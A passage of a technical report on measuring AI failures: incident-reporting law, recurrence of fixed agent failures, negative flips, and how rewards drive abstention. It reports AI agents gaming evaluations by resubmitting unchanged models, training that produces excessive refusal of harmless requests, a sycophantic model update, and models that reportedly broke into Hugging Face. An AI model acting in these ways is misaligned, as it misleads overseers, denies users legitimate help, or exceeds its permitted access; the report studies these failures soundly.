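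The measured time to recognise a failure depends on whose recognition counts, as an incident at OpenAI shows. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on the weekend of 11 July. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion about five days later, on 16 July, and OpenAI publicly named its own models as the source five days after that, on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports earlier signs of trouble. If those signs were part of the same failure, measuring from the break-in makes the result weeks too short.

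### When the legal clock starts

The EU AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which include deaths and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the current text. The provider of a high-risk AI system must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest permitted date depends on when the provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system became aware of the incident:

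- 15 days after awareness in most cases
- 10 days if someone has died
- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure

Meeting Article 73's 15-day reporting deadline doesn't show that a provider detected a failure quickly. Suppose a fault begins on 1 January and seriously injures someone on 1 February, but the provider and the user learn of the injury only on 1 May. A report on 16 May would meet the deadline, although it would come 135 days after the fault began. A provider that needs more time to investigate can send an incomplete report first. Article 73 also doesn't define awareness, so a company could dispute whether an unread alert or a misunderstood complaint starts the 15-day period. The European Commission published draft guidance on the article in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious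 AI incidents*, 2025).

It is unclear whether any provider has to report under Article 73 yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for reporting, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not postpone it. But the amendment did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product-safety laws.

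Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats the reporting duty as already in force for the product-safety group. The opposing argument is that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The amended Act also weakens the case for a present duty on existing products, because it generally exempts systems on the market before those rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A cautious provider would report despite these arguments.

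The position is clearer for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires these developers to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the EU's AI Office. The chapter containing this duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Unlike Article 73, Article 55 doesn't set a fixed number of days for reporting.

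## Measuring whether fixed failures come back

After a company detects a failure, it usually changes the prompt, the tools or the model and marks the problem as fixed. But the fix may do nothing, or it may work only on the case that somebody reported. A failure class is a set of failures with the same cause or pattern, and a recurrence is a new failure of the same class after a fix. The recurrence rate is

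recurrence rate = new failures of the class after the fix ÷ occasions on which the class could have appeared

Suppose a payment agent sometimes pays an invoice twice when the supplier sends a reminder. Before the fix, it paid twice after 12 of 600 reminders, or 2%. In the month after the fix, it paid twice after 3 of 100, or 3%, so there is no sign that the fix helped. The number of double payments fell from 12 to 3 only because there were fewer reminders.

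### Why closed tickets are a poor measure

A count of closed tickets measures how much repair work a team has done, not whether the repairs lasted. If the double payments come back five times and the team closes a new ticket each time, the count goes up by five. A team whose first fix worked would close only one ticket.

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) lists 118 failures by AI coding agents in one personal collection of files, nearly all within six weeks. Every failure received some kind of fix, so counting closed tickets would give a perfect score. But 39 came back, and only 8 stayed away for at least a week. The outcome of the other 71 was unknown, mostly because the study ended less than a week after the fix.

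The 39 recurrences are 33% of all the failures, or 83% of the 47 with a known outcome. The 83% is probably too high, because one recurrence is enough to show that a failure came back, while ruling out a recurrence takes at least a week. Neither figure is a recurrence rate as defined above, since the ledger doesn't record how many times each failure could have appeared.

Tickets are more useful if they stay linked to a class of failure. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes software that gives each class a fixed signature, such as the error message or the failed check. The software keeps checking for that signature after a fix, and a new match can reopen the investigation.

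### How broad to make the class

The recurrence rate depends heavily on how the company defines the class. These could all be figures for the same agent in the same month:

| Failure class | Failures after the fix | Occasions | Recurrence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays twice after a reminder sent as a PDF | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| Pays twice after any reminder | 3 | 100 | 3% |
| Makes any wrong payment | 20 | 2,500 | 0.8% |

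The narrowest class makes the fix look perfect because it leaves out nearly every case where the fault could return. The broadest class has more failures than the middle one but a lower failure rate, because most payments don't involve a reminder. It would also count wrong amounts as recurrences, although nobody tried to fix those.

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines failures by their cause. For each one, it records what the agent did wrong, when it happened, the condition that triggered it and what would have corrected it. Suppose an agent calculates a total but stops without saving the required report. If it later queries a database and stops without saving the results, that counts as the same failure, even though the task and file type differ. If it tries to save the file and the attempt fails, that counts as a different failure because it needs a different correction.

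The software sorted 961 failures into 505 groups, an average of fewer than two failures per group. Without a check on how similar the failures were across each whole group, it produced only 23 groups, one of which contained 650 failures. With a group that large, almost any new failure would count as a recurrence.

Similarity scores have the same problem. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) describes a 500-task run in which 115 of an agent's 142 failures (81%) were followed by a related failure, although the system was adding lessons throughout. "Related" means a similarity score above 0.8, and a lower cut-off could only raise that share. Early failures also had more chances to recur than late ones, since 490 tasks remained after task 10 but only ten after task 490.

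A company should write down the cause and trigger of a failure before it tests the fix, and check that two people independently sort new cases the same way.

### How many clean runs are enough

If a failure appears in a share p of relevant cases, the chance of seeing n clean runs with no fix at all is

chance of n clean runs = (1 − p)ⁿ

For a failure that appears in 2% of relevant cases, 50 clean runs would occur 0.98⁵⁰ = 36% of the time without any fix. The number of clean runs that brings this chance below 5% is ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), rounded up:

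| Failure rate before the fix | Chance of 50 clean runs with no fix | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 8% | 59 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

The rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the remaining failure rate at about 3/n after n clean runs, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. After 50 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 6%, three times the rate before the fix. After 300, it is probably below 1%.

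Even 149 clean runs don't show that the failure is gone. If the fix only halved the rate from 2% to 1%, the company would still have a 22% chance of seeing 149 clean runs. The old rate may also be uncertain. If the 2% came from 4 failures in 200 cases, the true rate could be as low as 0.8%, in which case the company would need about 370 clean runs.

A run counts only if it contains the trigger. If one payment in 20 involves a reminder, the company would need about 2,980 ordinary payments to get 149 relevant ones, so it is faster to write test cases with reminders. The cases also need to differ, because 149 runs on one invoice are weak evidence about other invoices. If staff notice only half of the failures in live use, the company needs about 300 cases with no observed failure instead of 149.

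Fewer runs are enough when the failure is common. *ANNEAL* (2026), which presents a system that writes lasting repairs for agents, reports 0 failures in 18 test tasks after one repair. Two other methods left 7 and 11 failures in the same number of tasks. By the rule of three, the remaining failure rate could still be as high as about 17%, but the difference between the methods is very unlikely to be luck. The tasks were reworded requests with the same underlying cause of failure, so the result doesn't show whether the repair prevents similar failures, such as one involving a different renamed field.

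### Separating the fix from luck

Teams often make a fix after an unusually bad week. Suppose an agent makes ten errors a week on average, and the number varies only by chance. The worst week in a 13-week quarter will have about 16. If the team responds with a fix that does nothing, the expected number for the next week is still ten, an apparent improvement of 38%. That week has a 95% chance of having fewer than 16 errors.

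Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An extreme result is usually partly luck, and the next result is likely to be closer to the average. The company should compare the weeks after the fix with a long period before it, not with the week that prompted the fix. If the failure isn't dangerous, the company can also apply the fix to a random half of the cases for a while, so that both halves face the same conditions.

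Another way to measure recurrence is to replay old cases with and without the fix. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi did this for five past failures, with three runs in each condition on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The agent completed four of the five tasks. One failure, forgetting to update counts in the documentation, occurred in all three runs without the fix and in neither of the two completed runs with it. The failures in the other three completed tasks never occurred, even without their fixes.

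A team that had replayed those three cases only with the fix would have wrongly credited the fix with preventing the failures. The newer model may have stopped making the mistakes, or the replay may not have reproduced whatever triggered them. Three runs are also very few, since a failure that occurs in 2% of runs has a 94% chance of not appearing in three. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 149 runs. All 30 sessions together cost about $3.55, so 149 runs of one case would have cost about $18.

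Huang and colleagues found that many failures don't reproduce on similar tasks even when nobody has fixed anything. They tested 119 explanations of failures by building new tasks with the same trigger and running the same agent on them. In 48 cases, the failure didn't recur on any of the new tasks. Only 20 failures recurred on at least two-thirds of the new tasks. Before using similar tasks to test a fix, an evaluator should check that the unfixed system fails on them.

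### Three tests of a fix

A fix should pass three kinds of test:

- The original case, to check that the reported failure has gone.
- Fresh variants with the same cause, which the person writing the fix has not seen.
- Unrelated cases that worked before, to check that the fix hasn't broken them.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied tests like these to security repairs that AI agents wrote for ordinary software. The top three agents stopped the original crash in over 97% of tasks. Their pass rates fell to 75–82% when the test included other inputs that could trigger the same flaw, and to about half when the software also had to keep working normally.

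In one example from an earlier benchmark, a program crashed because its compiler sometimes failed to bundle a long list of arguments. An agent added a check at the point of the crash, which stopped the reported failure. A similar operation on a different type of data could still trigger the flaw, and some inputs now produced wrong answers with no warning. PatchBench deliberately uses flaws whose cause is in a different place from the crash, so its pass rates are probably lower than they would be for ordinary bugs.

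*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) found both problems in software built around language models. Among failed repairs, 27% to 44% kept normal functions working but left the flaw open, depending on the agent. Another 11% to 25% closed the flaw but broke normal functions.

Fixes to agents can have the same side effects. In *Harness-R1* (2026), two frontier models were each given ten of a smaller agent's failures and wrote a change to the software around that agent. On the remaining tasks, their changes lowered the agent's success rate on average, though results varied a lot between repeats. Changes by a model trained to write them raised the success rate by 8.9 percentage points.

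### Negative flips

When an update improves the overall success rate, it can still break cases that used to work. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call these cases negative flips and measure them as

negative flip rate = cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong ÷ all cases

Suppose an agent succeeds on 800 of 1,000 cases. An update fixes 100 failures but breaks 60 cases that worked. The success rate rises from 80% to 84%, but the negative flip rate is 6%. People who relied on those 60 cases will see the updated agent as worse.

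Negative flips can occur even when overall accuracy doesn't change. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting points. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet their results differed on 10.4% of the images. If the first classifier was right and the second wrong on half of those images, replacing the first with the second would give a negative flip rate of 5.2%. In another experiment, they trained the new model to stay close to the old one, especially where the old one was right. This cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4% and left the overall error rate at about 30%.

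Newer studies of language models often divide by the number of cases the old version got right, which gives a higher figure (60/800, or 7.5%, in the example above). Sheng and Lu (2026) use this definition in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They tried to predict negative flips in open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using measures such as the model's confidence and how much its output had changed. No measure worked best for every task and update, so a company still has to rerun its old cases.

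The size of the loss varies widely between updates. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether documents are relevant to a search. Moving from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0 lost 22.6% of the previously correct judgments, while moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% with one of the prompts. Reverting an update isn't a safe remedy either, since going from Llama 3.1 back to Llama 3 lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgments.

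Chance alone can also produce an apparent negative flip. If an agent succeeds on a case 90% of the time, two runs of the same version have a 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% chance of a success followed by a failure. Running the unchanged system twice gives a baseline for these flips, as it does for calibration drift.

### One success compared with repeated success

A single successful rerun is weak evidence that a fix works. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants.

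Each question was run six times to calculate the chance that four randomly chosen runs would all be right. If five of the six runs are right, the single-run success rate is 83%, but the chance that all four chosen runs are right is only 5/15, or 33%. A family of four questions passes the strictest test only if all 16 chosen runs, four per question, are right.

| Model | One run | At least one of 16 runs | All 16 runs |
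|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single run and by 29.4 when all 16 runs must succeed. On average across the models, about half of the failures came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes got right. Rerunning a case several times would reveal the second kind of failure, which a single rerun can easily miss.

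Variants are also necessary, because failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its family. For the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had just one failed question. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failed runs, and the other three questions together accounted for 11. A team that tested a fix on only those three would probably have concluded that it worked.

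Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had made at least one model fail during development, so the gaps are likely to be smaller on everyday tasks.

### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, provide one of the broadest tests of whether fixes to language models generalise. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and obeying malicious instructions hidden in documents. Most of the work used small open models. The main measure is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

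gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

If a model's score rises from 60% to 80%, the method has closed half of the gap.

The fixes generalised well. For all ten failures, the top method improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also reduced the failures in almost all tests that used open-ended conversations, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents had tuned each method on three to five sets of tests. When they tuned one on a single test of hidden instructions, it closed 71% of the gap on that test but only 2% on a second, and it made results on a third slightly worse.

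The evidence on side effects is less reassuring. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten fixes, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them. The check for lost ability used only 200 test prompts, so it could reliably reject only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

The reported improvement on the tuning tests is also somewhat too high, because each winner was the best of roughly 150 methods and probably benefited from luck. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, which accounted for 26 of the 39 attempts at cheating.

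Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, so it is unknown how long the fixes last. A developer who uses such a fix should rerun the same tests after every later update.

### Fixing a failure by declining every similar case

A system can bring its recurrence rate to zero by refusing every case in the class. Suppose the payment agent used to handle 97% of reminders itself and now hands all of them to staff. After 300 reminders, it has made no double payments, and the rule of three puts the failure rate below 1%. But most of those handovers are over-abstentions.

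Hassanzadeh Aliabadi ran into this problem when replaying the fifth failure, in which an agent had greatly overestimated how long a task would take. A separate rule told the agent to put off non-essential work near a deadline, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined the task in all six runs. A simple count would have shown no recurrences with or without the fix. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi instead treated the runs as giving no result.

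Training can produce the same false success on a larger scale. Chen and colleagues had agents tune methods on a single test of harmful requests. The methods that made models refuse too many harmless requests closed 80% of the gap, while those that passed the check for excessive refusal closed 29%. In the worst case, a model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

Evaluators should report the recurrence rate together with coverage within the failure class before and after the fix. They should also test similar cases that the system ought to handle, such as reminders for invoices that are still unpaid. A right answer that becomes a refusal can count as a negative flip. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) uses this approach for questions about images and sets the cut-off for abstaining to limit how many previously correct answers the model loses.

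## How the chosen metric changes the system

Developers use metrics to train models, compare candidate models before a release, and set product targets. Each use can make guessing more or less common. The evidence is strongest for training, because researchers can train copies of one model that differ only in the reward. Evidence about releases and products comes mostly from companies' own accounts, in which several things usually changed at once.

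### Rewarding only right answers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers commonly train reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, with completion rate as the reward, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones. One unanswerable question asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, and they abstained less even in mathematics and science, where reasoning models are strongest. When one of the two, s1.1, was allowed to reason for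 longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of incomplete maths problems and got worse on another.

The models' written reasoning often included uncertainty that their final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved, but don't include this in their output.

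The 24% figure is good evidence that this kind of fine-tuning reduces abstention, but weaker evidence about the effect of rewarding right answers. It comes from two models whose developers trained them to imitate reasoning written by a third model, DeepSeek-R1, rather than rewarding them for right answers. The Tülu 3 models are more informative because their developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention generally improved during the earlier stages and fell after the stage that rewarded right answers. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025.

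In a controlled experiment, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". On CRAG, a set of factual questions with search results supplied, the model's accuracy rose from 48.8% to 60.3% and its abstention rate fell from 7.7% to 0.2%. Without search results, right answers rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points across four benchmarks, and wrong answers rose by an average of 10.2.

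### Adding a penalty for errors

In TruthRL, Wei and colleagues then changed only the reward for abstaining, from −1 to 0, which gives the scoring rule with L = 1.

The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with the average for its group. If a model gives one wrong answer and one "I don't know", the old reward scores both −1, so the model learns nothing from the pair. The new reward scores the abstention 0, above the wrong answer, so abstention becomes more likely. In a group of eight with two right answers, five wrong ones and one abstention, the average is −3/8, so training encourages the abstention. With five right and two wrong, the average is 3/8, so training discourages it. The model therefore learns to abstain when it would be wrong more often than right, which matches the 50% threshold implied by L = 1.

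With search results, and averaged over the four benchmarks, the two rewards gave these results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained or other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Abstention earns −1 | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Abstention earns 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The new reward lowered accuracy by 7.8 points and the error rate by 28.9 points. This trade was worthwhile for any use in which an error does more than about 0.27 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

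*Honesty over Accuracy* tested larger penalties by training copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles in which each character always lies or always tells the truth. Its method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer, with L between 0 and 20. The published scores imply that the copy trained without a penalty got 83.7% of the puzzles right and 16.0% wrong. The copy trained with L = 5 got 65.9% right and 0.6% wrong, so it is the better choice whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.15 points.

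The copies trained with penalties of 1 to 5 declined 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. Some of these abstentions may reflect the 4,096-token length limit rather than low confidence, so the difference is not clear evidence of good judgement. Before training, about 90% of the model's attempts at hard puzzles ran past the limit, and the penalty for a cut-off attempt was one and a half times the penalty for a wrong answer. The prompt also included an instruction to say "I don't know" if the model couldn't finish in time.

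### When the penalty teaches a model to refuse

With L = 20, the puzzle model ended up declining every puzzle. With L = 10, it declined about 90% of puzzles at one stage of training before the rate fell to about 40%.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan et al., 2026) explains how this can happen. Suppose a model would get half of its training questions right 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, and that a right answer earns 1 point while a wrong one loses 4.5. Answering then earns an average of 0.45 points on an easy question and loses 3.4 on a hard one, so the best policy is to answer only the easy ones. But if the model can't yet tell them apart well, the large losses on hard questions make it less likely to answer either kind.

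Once the model almost never answers, it rarely earns the points that would teach it to start again. Developers usually add a term that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that this pull fades at the same rate. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −1.475 towards 0, so a developer who watches only that curve will see what looks like steady improvement.

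Researchers produced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering 500 test questions that it could answer well fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that the signal from the hard questions caused the collapse, although the researchers chose the mix of questions so that always answering would lose points. In a single run with a larger model, the collapse lasted about 6,000 steps before the model recovered.

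The condition for collapse is realistic. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 12% of the questions in AA-Omniscience wrong, so if it answered every question, it would get at most 88% right and lose points at L = 9.

According to Che and colleagues, TruthRL avoided the problem, probably because its penalty was only 1 and always answering may not have lost points overall on its training questions.

### Why changing the penalty may change little

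A developer might expect to tune caution by adjusting the reward for abstaining. Wei and colleagues tried three values on CRAG, and Chow's rule gives the confidence threshold for each:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the model became more cautious as the reward rose, and that this reward gives direct control over the trade-off.

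Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, found that changing the reward gave much less control over how often models answered. They trained three models with the same three rewards and tested each on three sets of factual questions, without search results. Coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine cases. In the ninth, coverage rose when it should have fallen. Llama 3.1 8B answered 38% of the questions when abstaining lost half a point and 46% when it earned half a point.

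GRPO may be part of the explanation, because it divides each group's scores by their spread. In a group of eight with seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer counts as −2.65 after the division, whether the penalty was 1 or 9. Che and colleagues show that when answers are this rare, the algorithm acts as if every penalty were 1 and trains the model towards a 50% threshold, whatever threshold the developer intended.

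The same arithmetic applies to any group with only two kinds of outcome, so all three rewards in the table give identical training signals when a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers. The exact reward matters only in groups that also contain a right answer. Reinforced Hesitation used a version of the algorithm without the division, and its penalty changed behaviour a great deal. The division can't be the only factor, since Wei and colleagues used GRPO and still saw a clear response. Still, a developer who sets a penalty of 9 should measure the threshold the trained model actually follows.

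### Training the confidence and deciding later

Another approach makes the model answer every question and state its confidence, and leaves abstention to a cut-off applied afterwards. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty to the usual reward:

reward = y − (p − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the stated confidence. If the model reports its real chance of being right, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model still gains by finding the answer most likely to be right.

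Without the first term, a model could get a perfect score on the Brier penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, brings the loophole back even with the first term. An honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right would then score lower on average than a deliberately wrong one.

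Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA with some of the paragraphs removed. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The last two columns show averages over six other benchmarks.

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
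| With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The penalty reduced accuracy by 0.9 points on the training task but did not reduce it elsewhere. Discrimination also improved, with an AUROC of 0.69 compared with 0.50. The calibration error on other benchmarks is still large, at 0.21.

The models trained with the penalty were also instructed to analyse their uncertainty, which could have caused the improvement. Giving the same instructions to the model trained only on right answers lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing them from the model trained with the penalty raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. The reward therefore accounts for most of the improvement. The analysis more than doubled the length of the replies, so a company can drop it to cut costs and keep most of the benefit.

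In their mathematics experiments, Damani and colleagues first trained one variant of the model on 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis. This variant was the best calibrated of their models, but its accuracy on subjects other than mathematics was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for a model trained only to give right answers.

Che and colleagues recommend the same approach to fix collapse, because a model that always answers keeps receiving useful feedback. They also want to weight correct answers more heavily than the Brier penalty, because under the p² formula a model that is almost always wrong gains very little from a small improvement. When they doubled the weight on correct answers, their small model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy and calibration also improved. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method to confidence that the model states during its reasoning as well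 as at the end.

Zhang and colleagues question whether models need to learn abstention at all. They compared TruthRL with the same model before TruthRL training, withholding the original model's least certain answers so that coverage was equal. Of the questions that each method declined, the original model would have got about 84% wrong, so the two methods were equally good at choosing what to decline. TruthRL still had a lower selective risk (26.9% against 31.3%) because training had improved its answers. Wei and colleagues had attributed much of TruthRL's gain to better recognition of which questions the model could answer.

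Zhang and colleagues then trained models only for accuracy and added a small classifier that uses the model's internal state to estimate whether an answer is right. This method's selective risk averaged 1.5 points below TruthRL's, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the three models, and the methods were about equal on the other two. A company using the classifier can move the cut-off whenever its costs change, while a model trained to abstain has one level of caution built in. The tests covered short factual answers from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the result holds for agents.

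### Whether a warning in the prompt is enough

Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt would be much easier than retraining. *Honesty over Accuracy* tested whether this makes models abstain, using penalties of 1 to 100 on 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The models almost never abstained on school mathematics and never did on 1,273 medical exam questions, although they got 6–36% of the medical questions wrong. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 noted the risk of losing five points and wrote "I don't know" as the safest reply, but then gave a wrong number.

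The same paper also reports less discouraging results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no penalty to 20.8% at a penalty of 100. The models answered only 24–74% of these questions correctly, so even with perfect judgement they should have declined at least a quarter.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger response to a prompt that asks for a confidence figure, states the points for each outcome and adds principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. On PopQA, a question set with many obscure facts, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 97% to 56% and its selective risk from 53% to 36%.

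A further test suggests why the two studies disagree. Zong and colleagues changed one payoff at a time and recorded how many of GPT-5 mini's wrong answers it withheld and how many of its right answers it kept:

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Correct threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| 100 | −1 | 0.4 | 1% | 40% | 94% |
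| 1 | −100 | 0.4 | 99% | 47% | 91% |
| 1 | −1 | 40 | Never answer | 78% | 68% |

Raising the penalty for an error a hundredfold had almost no effect, though it should have made the model far more cautious. Offering 40 points for abstaining had a large effect, but the model should then have abstained every time, since no answer could be worth giving. *Honesty over Accuracy* varied only the penalty and always gave abstentions zero, whereas Zong and colleagues gave them a positive reward. Models also adjusted in the open-rubric study, where they were told the threshold and that an abstention counted as partly correct. So models seem to respond much more to credit for abstaining, and to a threshold they don't have to calculate, than to the size of a penalty. Harder questions probably also help, as the GPQA result suggests.

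Even the successful prompts leave models far from the best policy. Under the payoffs in the first row, GPT-5 mini with the full I-CALM prompt earned about 34 points per 100 questions, less than the 40 it would have earned by declining every question. The other two models in the main comparison, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, earned about 37 and 21.

Simple instructions can also make models abstain too often. When Zong and colleagues told models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of questions answered fell to 29% for GPT-5 mini and 0.2% for Llama 3 8B, while Gemini still answered 70%. A company can use a prompt to make a model more cautious, but it has to measure the result for each model.

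### Choosing which model to release

A metric can change what users get even if nobody trains on it. A developer choosing among the Reinforced Hesitation models by completion rate would release the one trained without a penalty. When scored with L = 20, that model gets −236 per 100 puzzles, while the one trained with L = 10 gets 56.

Once a developer makes such a choice, its effect is certain. It is much less clear how often laboratories choose this way, because they rarely publish how much each score counted in their release decisions.

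OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. In a post that May, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

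The same preference affected the release decision. Users in a small live trial seemed to like the new model, and it did well on the standard tests. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the model.

OpenAI's account comes from people who could see the training data and the decision, but it isn't an experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with a version trained without the ratings. The episode makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that approval ratings also discourage abstention. If users give a thumbs-up to 80% of replies that confirm a mistaken belief and to 60% of replies that question it, a model trained on those ratings will learn to confirm mistaken beliefs. Users who wanted an answer may rate "I can't verify that" even lower.

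### Over-refusal and vague hedging

Rewarding caution can also make a model decline problems it could solve. One older method, R-Tuning, finds questions that a model can't answer and trains it to say "I don't know" to them. Wei and colleagues used it to train a model on factual questions, then tested the model on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The original model had solved 83%. After R-Tuning, it declined 91% and solved 2.4%. A model trained with TruthRL on the same questions declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

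Even a well-behaved model may decline more than it needs to. The puzzle model trained with L = 1 declined about 19.5% of puzzles on the first attempt. When the developers asked again after each "I don't know", up to 64 times, its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, with almost no abstentions left. About four-fifths of the declined puzzles ended in a right answer. Asking again is an easy way to recover these answers where errors do little harm, but it also raised the error rate to about 7%.

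Hedging is harder to control because it can be counted as abstention. AbstentionBench counts a reply as an abstention if it communicates uncertainty or caveats, so a model that added a caveat to every reply could get perfect abstention recall. Its precision would fall, so anyone who trains on such a benchmark needs to reward both precision and recall. Kirichenko and colleagues concentrated on recall because precision was generally high, but nobody had tuned the models they tested to the benchmark.

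*Abstain-R1* (2026) addresses the vagueness by making the reward for an unanswerable question depend on both abstaining and correctly naming what is missing, so "it depends" gets a lower reward than "I need the dog's weight". A 3-billion-parameter model improved at both and kept its strong performance on answerable questions.

Rewards can also teach a model to abstain only on the kinds of question where abstaining is easy. *TIAR* (2026), a refinement of TruthRL, reports abstention recall of up to 100% on questions whose answers nobody knows but only about 47% on questions with a false premise, a gap that a single average would hide.

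### How much abstention counts in headline scores

At least one prominent ranking, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, takes account of abstention, but gives it little weight. The hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience makes up 5% of the index, so a model that abstained on every question it would have answered wrongly on that test could gain at most five points out of 100. Claude Fable 5.2 would gain about 2.9.

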